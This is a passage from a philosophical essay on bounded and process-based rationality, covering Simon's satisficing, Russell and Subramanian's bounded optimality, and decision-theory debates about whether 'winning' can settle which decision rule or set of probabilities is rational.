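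Carr adds that no list of limits is privileged, so verdicts on real people depend on context and convention in a way that verdicts about ideal rationality do not. She is right that someone has to choose the list. When we judge how Smith identifies trees, we can hold fixed only the general speed of human thought, or also the fact that Smith slept badly, and the verdicts may differ. But process-based verdicts were already relative to a range of situations, and they can be relative to a stated list of limits in the same way.

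A simpler argument for respecting limits is that nobody is required to do what they cannot do. This principle is doubtful for beliefs. Suppose Belinda has seen strong evidence that her son committed a crime but is psychologically unable to believe it. Feldman and Conee would say that her evidence still supports believing he is guilty. Someone using a process-based definition can say that Belinda's way of forming beliefs about her son is unreliable, and add that she had no better one to choose.

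### Simon's two kinds of rationality

Herbert Simon thought that economics and psychology meant different things by "rational". In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals within given constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. The only thing about a person that substantive rationality depends on is her goals. Once we know those and her circumstances, we can work out what she should do without knowing how she thinks.

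One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and a suitable number of calories. Given the prices and contents of the available foods, there is one substantively rational diet, and it doesn't depend on the chooser's mathematical ability. To judge procedural rationality, we would look at how the person searched for it. The simplex algorithm is a standard method for such problems, and mathematicians compare it with other methods by how much computing time each needs.

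Some problems have a best answer that no feasible search will find. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion routes to compare, and each extra city multiplies the number. Simon saw no point in prescribing the best route if nobody has a procedure for finding it with acceptable effort. For such problems, he wanted a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

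Of the two, procedural rationality is clearly closer to a process-based definition. But the word "appropriate" is as vague as "soundly" was in Pacuit's account of Bob and his umbrella. A defender of process-based definitions can call deliberation appropriate when it tends to reach the goal with a reasonable amount of time and computing power. The standard then depends on the salesman's goal, since a procedure that finds short routes may be useless for finding scenic ones.

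### Good enough

Simon had already described one such procedure in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer that exceeds it. The $15,000 is his aspiration level, the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. He raises it if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. Simon later called this procedure "satisficing".

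One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are acceptable. Simon replies that the seller may never face that choice, because offers often come one at a time and he must answer each before he sees the next. In other cases, the reason to accept a satisfactory option is to save effort. Simon estimated that sixteen chess moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible one, he could reduce the lines he examined in two trial positions to fewer than 100.

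How well the procedure works depends on the aspiration level. Someone who buys the first car on the lot may have satisficed, but with a level so low that the method is worthless. Working out the best level can also be as hard as solving the original problem. Suppose the house seller has three days and must take whatever he is offered on the last one. Each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On day three he can expect $15,000 on average, so on day two he should refuse anything lower. If he follows that rule, he gets $18,000 a third of the time and $15,000 on average otherwise, so at the start of day two he can expect $16,000 on average. On day one he should therefore accept only $18,000.

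In an appendix, Simon proves the general rule behind this calculation. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get if he waits and sets his later prices well. But to apply the rule, the seller needs the probabilities of the offers on every later day, which few people selling a house could supply. Simon expects a real seller to start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

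### Deciding how long to decide

One possible definition keeps the old standard of maximising expected utility but counts thinking as a cost. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971 under the name type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality is the ordinary kind, which ignores those costs.

Working out how much to think also takes thought. Suppose a chess player has three minutes for her next move. To be type II rational, she should examine whichever lines of play lead to the best move she could find in that time. But to find those lines, she would have to compare many ways of using the three minutes. The comparison takes up some of that time, so she should first decide how long to spend on it, and that decision takes time too. At some point she has to start examining moves without having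 calculated that this is the best moment to start.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian traced the difficulty to what Good was optimising. As they read him, type II rationality concerns the best deliberation for one particular decision. In practice, chess programs use crude rules, such as a limit on how many moves to look ahead. In any single position, some other set of calculations would probably do better, so it is hard to see how a type II rational player could defend the rule, though she could easily defend it as a policy for a thousand games.

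Simon accepted that we can describe satisficing formally as optimisation that takes the required computation into account, by calculating the best point to stop. He didn't think this restored the old standard, because the practical task was still to devise procedures that people could carry out, and the formal description does not supply any.

### From choosing actions to choosing programs

Russell and Subramanian propose to evaluate whole programs instead of single actions or single episodes of thinking. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better. With E for a set of possible environments and e for one of them, their definition is:

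l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l in L_M

V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × U(the history of e when M runs l)

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the machine, or "architecture". At each step it takes the program, the program's internal state and what the agent currently perceives, and it produces a new internal state and an action.
- L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is one of them.
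- p(e) is the probability that the agent will find itself in environment e.
- U is a utility function. It assigns a number to each complete history of the environment.
- V is the expected value of running l on M, which averages those numbers over the environments.
- "argmax" picks out the program for which V is highest, and l_opt is that program.

A perfectly rational agent also maximises expected utility, but over every conceivable mapping from observations to actions. A given machine cannot implement most of these mappings, because it could not produce each action in time. A chess program that searches the game to its end would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time because the search might take 10^50 times too long. Bounded optimality excludes such a mapping from the start. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different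 programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of those programs must have the best expected results under tournament rules.

The change from actions to programs also stops the regress, because nobody has to work out the argmax during the game. The best program may contain a crude instruction such as "search for two minutes, then move", and the program's results over the whole range of games justify it. This is the most exact form of the process-based idea, with the program as the process, M as the agent's limits and E as the range of situations.

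An agent's limits can change which behaviour is best as well as how well it performs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would gain if neither did. If players with unlimited computing power repeat the game for a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone) is for them to betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with sufficiently limited memory also have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

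This form of bounded optimality cannot express some cases because its environment responds only to what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, Omega examines how the agent thinks and fills or empties box B before the agent has done anything, so the formalism gives no guidance on how to treat the puzzle.

The definition also doesn't specify where U comes from. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent and its environment. It defines the designer's problem, and the program need not contain a representation of U.

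### Sorting the mail

Their main illustration is a machine that sorts letters into bins by postcode. It must sort each letter before the next one arrives, but the arrival time isn't known in advance. The machine has a set of recognition procedures, some fast and some accurate, and its program is an ordered list of them. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current one using the output of the best procedure it has finished. A letter scores 1 in the correct bin, 0 in the wrong bin, and at least 0 in a reject bin.

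A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and reads 60 per cent of postcodes correctly, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and reads 90 per cent. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a rejected letter scores 0. The quick procedure finishes in time for 80 per cent of letters, so alone it scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The slow one finishes in time for 40 per cent and scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the machine runs the quick one and then the slow one, it has only the quick answer for 60 per cent of letters and both answers for 20 per cent. It then scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is higher than either procedure scores alone on the same hardware.

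Russell and Subramanian simulated a larger version with 40 neural networks of different speeds. An existing mail sorter used a single network, so they compared the best sequence with the best single network. Both did best at around six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7 per cent higher. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable, because it nearly always had some answer ready. These figures depend on an assumed relation between a network's speed and its accuracy. The sequence is provably optimal, but only among programs of this simple kind and when the arrival probabilities are known.

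The best program depends on the scores as well as the hardware. If the post office decided that a misdirected letter was far worse than a rejected one, the best program might reject every letter for which it had only the quick answer, even if the machine, the letters and the arrival times stayed the same.

### What a minute is worth

Other tasks have no deadline, but time spent thinking could be used for something else. Suppose Ana enters a competition with a prize worth V for the correct answer. Procedure A, a full calculation, takes her 10 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Procedure B, an educated estimate, takes 2 minutes and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Each minute she spends on the problem could go to something else worth c to her. She can't tell whether an answer is right before she submits it, so she can't try B first and use A only if B fails.

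The expected value of each procedure, after subtracting the cost of her time, is:

A: 0.90V − 10c

B: 0.75V − 2c

A is better only if 0.15V is greater than 8c, which means that the prize must be worth more than about 53 minutes of her time. Let a minute be worth $1:

| Prize | Value of A | Value of B | Better procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $26 | $28 | B |
| $100 | $80 | $73 | A |

Ana's abilities and the puzzle are the same in both rows, but the value of success differs, and this changes which procedure is rational. If she cared only about getting the right answer, her time wouldn't matter to her and A would be rational for any prize. B would be rational for any prize if the competition closed in five minutes. Someone who saw her use B could easily mistake her reasonable indifference to a small prize for an inability to do the calculation.

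Russell and Subramanian prove the general version for their simple machines. When delay reduces utility at a fixed rate, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the utility lost during its running time.

Psychologists apply the same reasoning to people under the name resource rationality. On this view, a person is rational if she uses the mental strategy that best balances expected benefit against the time and effort of thinking. The psychologist Tom Griffiths defends a closely related standard, bounded optimality, in a short essay for general readers on the website Edge. He points out that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. He also suggests that some behaviour that looks irrational may be a good use of limited mental resources.

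To apply resource rationality, we need to know which strategies a person has, how much time and effort each takes, and how much the person values success. I stipulated all three in Ana's case. Simon's central argument in 1955 was that people generally do not know how much time and effort their strategies take, and have no fixed weights for combining different kinds of benefit. This makes it hard for them to choose strategies by calculation, as Ana could. It matters less if we only want to judge a habit from outside, because a habit can balance effort against success well even if the person does not know the figures. Psychologists who explain behaviour this way, as in rational analysis, still have to assume what people are trying to achieve.

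Ecological rationality, a term associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, is the fit between a heuristic, or rule of thumb, and the environment in which someone uses it. Simon describes an old experiment that illustrates why the environment matters. The experimenters show people a random sequence of 70 per cent Xs and 30 per cent Os, and reward them for each correct prediction. Always predicting X would be right 70 per cent of the time. Nearly everyone looks for a pattern instead and predicts X about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right on only 58 per cent of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But if the sequence were a repeating pattern of seven Xs and three Os, people who looked for a pattern could soon predict every symbol, while those who always predicted X would still be right only 70 per cent of the time.

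Looking for patterns does badly in one environment and very well in another. Whether it is a good general habit depends on how often people meet real patterns, which the experiment was not designed to measure. An assessment of ecological rationality takes the environment and a measure of success as given, and here the measure is the number of correct predictions.

### Finding the best program

Under bounded optimality, the best program is always one the machine can run, but people may not be able to find it. Russell and Subramanian, for example, acknowledge that they do not know the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. If we say that Bob falls short because an undiscovered program for his brain would serve him better, we are again holding him to a standard he has no way of meeting.

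They partly address this for machines like the mail sorter by showing that a learning method with enough examples can, with high probability, come within a small margin of the best program. But they note that the learning method in this proof is outside the agent. The engineer finds the program, and the sorter runs it. Ana has no engineer, and looking for a better way to solve puzzles takes time she could have spent solving them.

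They also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there is some fixed number k such that

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

for every rival program l′ and every n above some minimum. Here n measures how complex an environment is, and V* is a program's worst result among the environments of that complexity. The machine kM is the same as M but k times as fast, or with k times the memory. A program passes if a fixed increase in computing power would make its worst results at least as good as any rival's, however complex the environment becomes. This is similar to the way computer scientists compare algorithms by how their running times grow, ignoring constant factors.

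The weaker property makes it possible to build a program for cases where nobody knows how much time it will have. The engineer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on, and has the machine run them in order. If the deadline turns out to be t seconds, one program in the series was built for a deadline of at least t and less than 2t. That program and all the earlier ones take less than 4t seconds together, so a machine four times as fast will finish them within t. With this fixed increase in speed, the combined program can do as well as programs built for each deadline.

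The construction works for many time pressures but not for many goals, because Russell and Subramanian require every value function in the group to rank the agent's actions in the same order, so that only the effect of delay varies. When delay makes an answer less valuable, someone must also tell the program what quality of answer is good enough to stop at. Like Simon, they call this an aspiration level, and its correct setting depends on how much value is lost to delay.

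The asymptotic property is too lenient a standard for judging a person. Bob can't have a brain four times as fast, and the definition sets no upper limit on k, the speedup his method might need. It is more practical to compare his method with those he could have discovered and learned with reasonable effort. This is close to how we already judge people. We might criticise a doctor for ignoring a well-known test, but hardly for failing to invent it. The standard is vaguer, though, because there is no sharp line between what Bob could have learned and what he couldn't.

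### Bounded agents without an ideal

The philosopher Elijah Millgram objects to starting from an ideal and then allowing for limits. In *Bounded Agency* (2019), he distinguishes two versions of bounded rationality. In the older one, there is a correct procedure in principle, such as maximising expected utility, and heuristics are substitutes that take less time and computing power. In the newer one, there may be no correct procedure for the heuristics to approximate. Millgram prefers the newer version because almost nobody has preferences orderly enough to yield a utility function. If a person's preferences don't yield one, it makes no sense to say that she fell short of maximising her utility.

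He extends the argument from rationality to agency, by which he means the ability to keep to a course despite disturbances. A ball kicked towards a car may miss if the wind blows, but a person walking to the car will correct for the wind and step around obstacles. People have different ways of staying on course, and each fails in some circumstances. A social climber who acts only on his desire for standing among the nobility has nothing to do after a revolution abolishes the aristocracy. Someone who lives by plans does well where life is stable but badly in a failed state. Someone who does more of whatever feels good can adapt when old goals become irrelevant, but is vulnerable to addiction.

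An ideal agent would have to stay on course in all circumstances, which would mean changing its whole way of operating as circumstances changed. Millgram doubts that we can make sense of this. The social climber persists because he wants standing among the nobility. If he became a planner with other motives, it is hard to say what would make his new course the same as the old one, or why he would still care about it. Millgram concludes that we should study the various kinds of bounded agent one by one, as old-fashioned botanists studied plants.

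This is a good argument against an agent that is ideal in every environment, but bounded optimality does not involve one. It compares programs for the same machine over a stated range of environments, and the best one may do very badly outside that range. Millgram's point about utility functions is harder to answer. It does not apply to the mail sorter, because the post office chooses the scores. When we apply the definition to a person's own ends, no one chooses the scores for her, and if her preferences do not determine U, they do not determine a best program either.

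Satisficing partly solves the problem of identifying the goal. Simon considers someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, with no common scale for weighing them. She can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all. We can then ask how reliably her way of searching finds such a job, without needing a utility function. But the minimums now define the goal, as U did before. If she raises the salary minimum and drops the climate minimum, a different way of searching may become the rational one.

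### A definition with the goal as an input

A recent definition from AI research makes the place of the goal unusually easy to see. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, wanted to describe an agent that can achieve many different goals without being perfect at any of them. They call it a bounded goal-conditioned agent. It follows a policy, π, which takes the history so far and a goal, ψ, and returns an action. The policy must satisfy

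P(ψ achieved | π) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(ψ achieved | best possible policy)

for every goal ψ in a set Ψ_n, from any permitted starting state. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the failure rate that the definition allows. The set Ψ_n contains goals made up of at most n steps in sequence, together with either/or combinations of such sequences. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

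Richens and colleagues use "bounded" in a different sense from "bounded optimality". They limit how far the agent's success may fall below that of the best policy, but they don't limit its computing power. They assume only this level of competence, without requiring the agent to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and prove that anyone with access to the policy of a sufficiently capable agent could extract an approximate model of the agent's environment.

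One example is a maintenance robot whose goal is either to repair a faulty machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, finding an engineer may be better, and the definition measures how well the robot's choices serve the goal it was given. The set Ψ_n may contain a huge number of goals, but the policy cannot return an action until someone supplies one of them. If breaking the machine were also in the set, a robot with that goal would have to meet the same success condition.

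## The objection that the definition leaves the goal unstated

Dana plays ten games of chess against her seven-year-old son Leo and loses eight of them, although she is much the stronger player. Whenever Leo falls behind, she leaves a piece undefended and waits for him to notice. Last month she played ten games at full strength. Suppose the two methods had these results:

| Dana's method | Games she won | Games after which Leo asked for another |
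|---|---|---|
| Playing at full strength | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Leaving pieces for Leo to find | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Dana's new method is terrible if her goal is to win, but skilful if her goal is to keep Leo interested in chess. The maintenance robot in the previous section could not act until someone gave it a goal, so we knew which goal to judge it by. Nobody gave Dana a goal, and a process-based definition doesn't determine which column we should use.

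### Five premises

We can set out the objection as follows:

1. A process-based definition yields verdicts only relative to a goal.
2. We also want to call people irrational without that qualification.
3. To do so, we have to know which goal counts.
4. Several goals often fit what a person does, and they give opposite verdicts.
5. The definition does not choose among them.

The conclusion is that the definition needs a separate theory of goals.

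Premise 1 is true of the schema from the first section, but a definition can avoid it by naming a goal. The economist Robin Hanson does this in *The Costs of Rationality* (2009), a LessWrong post in which being more rational means "better believing what is true, given one's limited info and analysis resources". Hanson warns that rationality in this sense can make people less popular, less loved or less successful. His definition covers what Dana believes about the position on the board but not whether she should leave her bishop undefended, so the premise is still true for choices.

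Premise 2 is easier to resist, because plenty of useful words are relative in the same way. An old-fashioned light bulb turns most of its electricity into heat, which makes it inefficient as a lamp but not as a heater for a pet lizard's tank. Engineers can use the word "efficient" without a theory of what people ought to want. One commenter on Hanson's post took this view of rationality, arguing that people can pursue any goal rationally and that the definition should leave out the details of the goal.

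The comparison works well for assessing methods but less well for criticising people. If we tell Dana that her play was irrational relative to winning, she can answer that she wasn't trying to win, and if that is true, the criticism fails. So when we call someone irrational without naming a goal, we usually mean relative to the goals they actually have, and we can be wrong about what those are.

Premise 3 is slightly too strong. If Dana had moved her pieces at random while reading her phone, she would have lost every game and probably bored Leo as well. We could criticise that method without knowing which of the two goals she had. We need to narrow the candidate goals only until our assessment of the method is the same for each one that remains.

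How often they disagree, as premise 4 claims, depends on the activity. People who run for a bus nearly always want to catch it. The goal is harder to identify in games, conversations and careers, because people often pursue several aims at once, and the best method for one can be a poor method for another.

Premise 5 also needs a small correction. Yudkowsky's definition of instrumental rationality refers to achieving *your* values, so it excludes the goals of onlookers. If Leo's grandfather thinks a parent should always play to win, that has no bearing on whether Dana is rational. But "your values" does not distinguish what Dana told herself at breakfast from what she wants during the game, or from what she would care about most after thinking it over.

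With these corrections, the narrower conclusion is that a process-based definition needs a theory of goals when we want to criticise a person without qualification and her method suits some of her possible goals but not others. Three other objections would be more serious if they succeeded.

### Triviality

Any behaviour succeeds at some goal. If a chess player forgets her clock and runs out of time in a winning position, she fails to win, but her behaviour achieves the goal of losing on time.

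We can construct such a goal for any process at all. Let π be the process, and let h be a complete history of what happens. Then define a utility function as follows:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would have produced, and 0 otherwise.

An agent who follows π always scores 1, and no other process can score more. She reaches this goal reliably, in every situation, and because of how π works, so the schema's other conditions do not rule out the case. If the definition allows any goal, nobody is ever irrational.

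The obvious reply is that the goal must be one the agent has. The player who forgot her clock did not want to lose on time, so losing on time doesn't count as success. This reply is correct, but some fact about her must make winning her goal, and the definition doesn't say what kind of fact. Formal results on inferring goals confirm that her behaviour alone may not determine her goal.

People often give the same name to a weaker complaint. In the discussion of *The Costs of Rationality*, a commenter pointed out that if we define rationality as winning, "rationalists always win" is a tautology. Another replied that the slogan is that rationalists *should* win, and that we should expect rationality and success to go together only on average and over the long term. A third said that Yudkowsky was describing a feature of the ordinary idea of rationality that causal decision theory had failed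 to capture, and had never meant the slogan as a definition.

The tautology is fairly harmless. Every definition makes some sentence true automatically, and we can still discover that a particular method fails. The commenter who raised the complaint had a better point about a third use of "rationality", to mean reasoning with evidence, logic and probability. Whether people who reason that way achieve more of what they want is an empirical question, but anyone who switches between this use and the tautological one can make it look settled.

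### Circularity

Suppose Dana, a strong player, loses eight games. We reason that she would not have lost them if she had wanted to win, and conclude that she wanted to keep Leo interested. Leo is interested, so we call her method rational. But we worked out her goal by assuming that she was choosing sensibly, so we could hardly have found her choices irrational.

Discussions of "winning" can easily take this form. In *Rationally Irrational*, the LessWrong writer HungryTurtle argued that winning too much can be harmful because it deprives people close to you of the chance to win and makes them anxious. A commenter replied that winning just means accomplishing your goals. By that definition, someone who cares about her friends' feelings hasn't won if she beats them and they go home miserable. The reply is sound if she cared about their feelings all along, but empty if we add a new goal to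 her list whenever an apparent success turns out badly.

Under Hanson's post, one commenter said that rationality helps people achieve even "non-rational" goals, such as poisoning a reservoir or marrying someone who will make them miserable. Another replied that anyone who decides to pursue such a goal must at least believe it will benefit her. But if we infer that belief from the decision alone, no decision could count as evidence that she acted against her own view of her interests.

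We can avoid the circle when we have evidence about the goal that doesn't come from the behaviour we are judging. We could ask Dana what she was trying to do. We could watch her play her sister, whom she beats whenever she can, or see whether she looks pleased when Leo takes her queen. Any of this could have shown that she was trying to win and playing badly. Roxanne's investigation of her petrol gauge, by contrast, could never have shown that the gauge was wrong.

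Some of this evidence still requires us to assume a little rationality. If Dana tells us she wanted to keep Leo interested, we assume she knows her own mind and chooses words that express it. But we can assume she describes her aims competently without assuming she plays chess competently, so her answer can still count against her play.

### Lack of guidance

Suppose Dana asks how she ought to play, and we tell her to use whatever method best achieves her goal. She learns almost nothing from this if she knows her goal, and nothing if she is torn between winning and encouraging Leo.

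A definition of rationality doesn't have to give advice, just as a definition of health doesn't have to cure anyone. The definition identifies what research should measure, and the useful advice comes from research on particular methods, such as how children react to losing. This is a fair answer for a person whose goal is clear. It doesn't help Dana while she is torn between goals, because she can learn from research how well each method serves each goal but not how much each goal matters.

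### Restricting the goals

One answer to the objection is to limit which goals are admissible. In the comments on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky required "that your goals not call for any particular ritual of cognition". Having some hot chocolate is a goal that meets this requirement. A commenter's example of a goal that fails it is getting the answer to a division problem *as computed by the Newton-Raphson algorithm*, a standard method of successive approximation.

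The restriction lets Yudkowsky judge methods by their results, which would be impossible if using the method were itself the result. Without it, Charles could say that his goal was to decide about umbrellas by Ouija board, and he would succeed every time. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem could likewise say that her goal was to reason causally.

But the restriction is too weak to answer the objection. Winning and keeping Leo interested both satisfy it, since neither requires Dana to think in any particular way. Many trivial goals also satisfy it, such as losing on time, which a player could achieve by any train of thought.

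It also excludes some ordinary goals. A person who wants to solve a crossword without looking anything up cares about how she gets the answers, and a mathematician may want to understand a proof as well as have one. One reply to Yudkowsky made the general point that most things people want favour some ways of thinking over others. A defender could allow such goals and exclude only those that someone adopts to protect a method from criticism. That seems closer to what Yudkowsky intended, but it requires knowing why a person has the goal.

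We could instead exclude goals that are bad for the person or for the world. The commenter who spoke of "non-rational" goals defined them as goals with a negative net worth, but admitted that this raises the question of how to measure worth. Another participant observed that pursuing one goal nearly always means doing less well at others, so nearly every goal looks harmful when judged by some other goal. To exclude the harmful ones, we need to know which goals matter most, and the restriction was supposed to help us avoid that question.

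The remaining option is to supply a theory of goals. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to identify goals from what people say, what they would want on reflection, the function of a behaviour, and deliberation about ends. A process-based definition can be combined with any of these approaches, but the resulting judgements about rationality will be only as secure as the theory of goals they depend on.

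### A second gap: beliefs and decision rules

Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality requires a probability for each environment as well as a utility function, so settling the goal completely would not be enough to apply it. The post office can supply both for its mail sorter. But a person who knows exactly what she wants still needs probabilities, and a rule for choosing when she is unsure of them.

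Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that an appeal to "winning" supplies neither. They are AI safety researchers who focus mainly on decisions about the very long-term future. They dispute the claims that we can choose between evidential and causal decision theory by seeing which gets more utility, and that precise probabilities "outperform" vaguer ones. They examine four possible meanings of "winning".

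A strategy is dominated, in their broad sense, if you are certain that some other strategy would leave you better off. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will rain and a 60 per cent chance that it won't. He would pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains, and $6 for one worth $10 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $12 and gets back $10, so he loses $2 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and use it to argue that a rational person's probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

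Bob can meet that condition by giving rain a 10 or a 90 per cent chance, so it hardly restricts what he believes about the weather. Clifton and DiGiovanni add that such arguments show that someone who avoids dominated strategies acts *as if* she had some prior (probabilities held before seeing the evidence) and some utility function. The arguments don't show that she must write down probabilities and calculate with them, or that the prior that fits her choices matches anything she believes.

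She may not have precise probabilities at all. Suppose Bob can say only that the chance of rain is between 5 and 25 per cent. With his original utilities, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 9.5 at the low end of the range and 7.5 at the high end, while carrying it always gives him 8. Three reasonable-looking rules then disagree:

| Rule | Leave it | Carry it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
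| Use the middle of the range (15 per cent) and maximise expected utility | 8.5 | 8 | Leave |
| Maximin: choose the highest worst-case expected utility | 7.5 | 8 | Carry |
| Minimax regret: choose the smallest worst-case shortfall from the better option | 0.5 | 1.5 | Leave |

Bob's goal is the same in every row. Leaving the umbrella is better if the day is dry, and carrying it is better if it rains, so neither choice is a sure loss. A ban on dominated strategies therefore doesn't determine which rule he should use. For longer sequences of choices, Clifton and DiGiovanni point to a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which lets people with imprecise probabilities choose among whole plans without exposing themselves to sure losses.

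**Good results in the long run.** Suppose Bob has five forecasters and keeps adjusting how much he trusts each one based on its record. Some methods for doing this guarantee that his average shortfall from the best forecaster shrinks towards zero over time. But the guarantee depends on seeing the outcomes and being able to try again. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that they can do neither for the outcomes they care about most. Nobody has observed whether a given intervention on an advanced AI system prevents a catastrophe, and some mistakes would be permanent.

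This objection is strong for decisions about the far future, but much weaker for decisions like whether to carry an umbrella. Bob finds out every evening whether the forecast was right, and getting soaked once doesn't stop him from choosing better the next day. Where feedback is quick and errors are reversible, long-run performance can guide a person's choices.

Some people defend a method by its record. They argue, for example, that good results in forecasting geopolitical events justify some trust in similar guesses about which actions will improve the distant future. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that a record is useful only if whatever made the method work before is still present. Gut feeling may be good for judging character and bad for picking shares, and we have some idea why. Even a cautious forecaster who relies on past frequencies has to decide which past cases are similar enough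 to count, the same difficulty Bob faced with his four descriptions of one morning.

Our beliefs about what made a method work also need support. If we support them only by how well our ways of forming beliefs have worked, we start a regress. We can't justify an appeal to simplicity by its past success either. "Simple explanations tend to be right" and "simple explanations tended to be right until today" fit all the evidence so far equally well, and we prefer the first partly because it is simpler.

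A defender of process-based definitions can answer that reliability is a fact about the world. If Bob's forecasts will be right 90 per cent of the time next year, his method is reliable, even if he can't prove that next year will resemble this one. So the definition has content without a prior, at least where there are enough similar cases to give a success rate, which a one-off decision may lack. But someone choosing between methods now has to estimate their future success rates, and this answer doesn't help with that.

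People sometimes reject a decision rule because it permits behaviour that seems intuitively wrong. Critics of imprecise probabilities complain that some versions permit a well-meaning person to support a charity that spreads malaria over one that fights it, because the remote consequences of each are so uncertain. Clifton and DiGiovanni do not see how this could be an argument for someone who judges actions by their consequences. Intuitions can help us guess which actions will turn out well, but if we require a rational rule to agree with them, we are no longer judging rules by their results.

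### Higher payoffs in a single game

Newcomb's problem seems to offer a more concrete way to compare decision rules, because people who take only box B leave with more money on average. Some evidential decision theorists use this result against causal decision theory, in what philosophers call the "Why Ain'cha Rich?" argument. Weatherson (2024) replies in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* with a game in which evidential decision theory does worse than one version of causal decision theory.

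A fair coin lands, and only the player, Chooser, sees it. Chooser then publicly says "Up" or "Down", and a Demon guesses how the coin landed. The Demon wants to guess correctly and has already predicted, almost infallibly, what Chooser would say after heads and after tails. Chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
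| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Up is better whatever the Demon guesses, so every theory recommends it. The theories differ after tails. If the Demon has predicted that Chooser would say "Up" either way, hearing "Up" gives it no information and it guesses at random, so Chooser can expect 34, the average of 40 and 28. If the Demon has predicted "Down" after tails, hearing "Down" tells it that the coin landed tails, and Chooser gets 44. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as a sign of what the Demon predicted, so she compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". The Demon can then always tell from her answer how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

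A causal theory defended by Dmitri Gallow also counts what each choice would earn if the Demon had predicted the other one. Saying "Up" when the Demon expected "Down" makes it wrongly guess heads, which pays 40. Saying "Down" when it expected "Up" makes it guess at random, which pays 22 on average. The totals are 34 + 40 = 74 for Up and 22 + 44 = 66 for Down, so Gallow's Chooser says "Up" after tails too. The Demon therefore learns nothing from her answers and always guesses at random. The Chooser's average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

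Weatherson does not conclude that Gallow's theory is right, since it earns less than evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem. He thinks that for almost any two theories, we can find one game where the first does better and another where the second does. In this game, the comparison even depends on the 400 payoff, which is irrelevant where the theories disagree because it is available only after heads, when both Choosers say "Up". If we replace the 400 with any positive amount below 60, both make the same choices as before, but the evidential Chooser now has the higher average.

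The argument targets theories that assess a choice from the point at which the agent makes it. Weatherson leaves open whether theories that assess a whole policy in advance can appeal to average winnings, so he has not refuted Yudkowsky's use of the argument. But such theories have already taken a side on which facts to hold fixed. In a passage quoted in the online post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer*, Caspar Oesterheld suspects that the difficulty is general, and that agreeing on a measure of performance is probably as hard as agreeing on a decision theory. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is any well-defined fact about which theory is better, comparing the dispute to arguments about the best programming language.

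One commenter on another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Rationality is systematized winning*, proposed replacing "win" with "maximise expected utility", because winning is an outcome and an agent can only try to achieve it. This wording is more precise, but it doesn't specify which probabilities to use, and evidential and causal decision theorists both claim to maximise expected utility.

### Principles other than success

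Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than their results. Their examples include giving equal probability to outcomes we have no reason to distinguish, preferring simpler hypotheses, giving more weight to hypotheses that make our observations more likely, and deferring to people who know more and reason at least as well. They don't claim that such principles are objective truths, and they expect people to compare them by reflection, as people do in ethics. They favour suspending judgement when the principles don't settle a belief.

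Some readers questioned whether anyone needed persuading, and one said he knew of nobody who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to determine what to do. Clifton and DiGiovanni replied that they often see people appeal to performance without specifying what they mean by it. The readers have a fair point about what opponents believe, but it doesn't affect the argument. It also suggests that the conclusion about dominated strategies is less controversial than the post implies.

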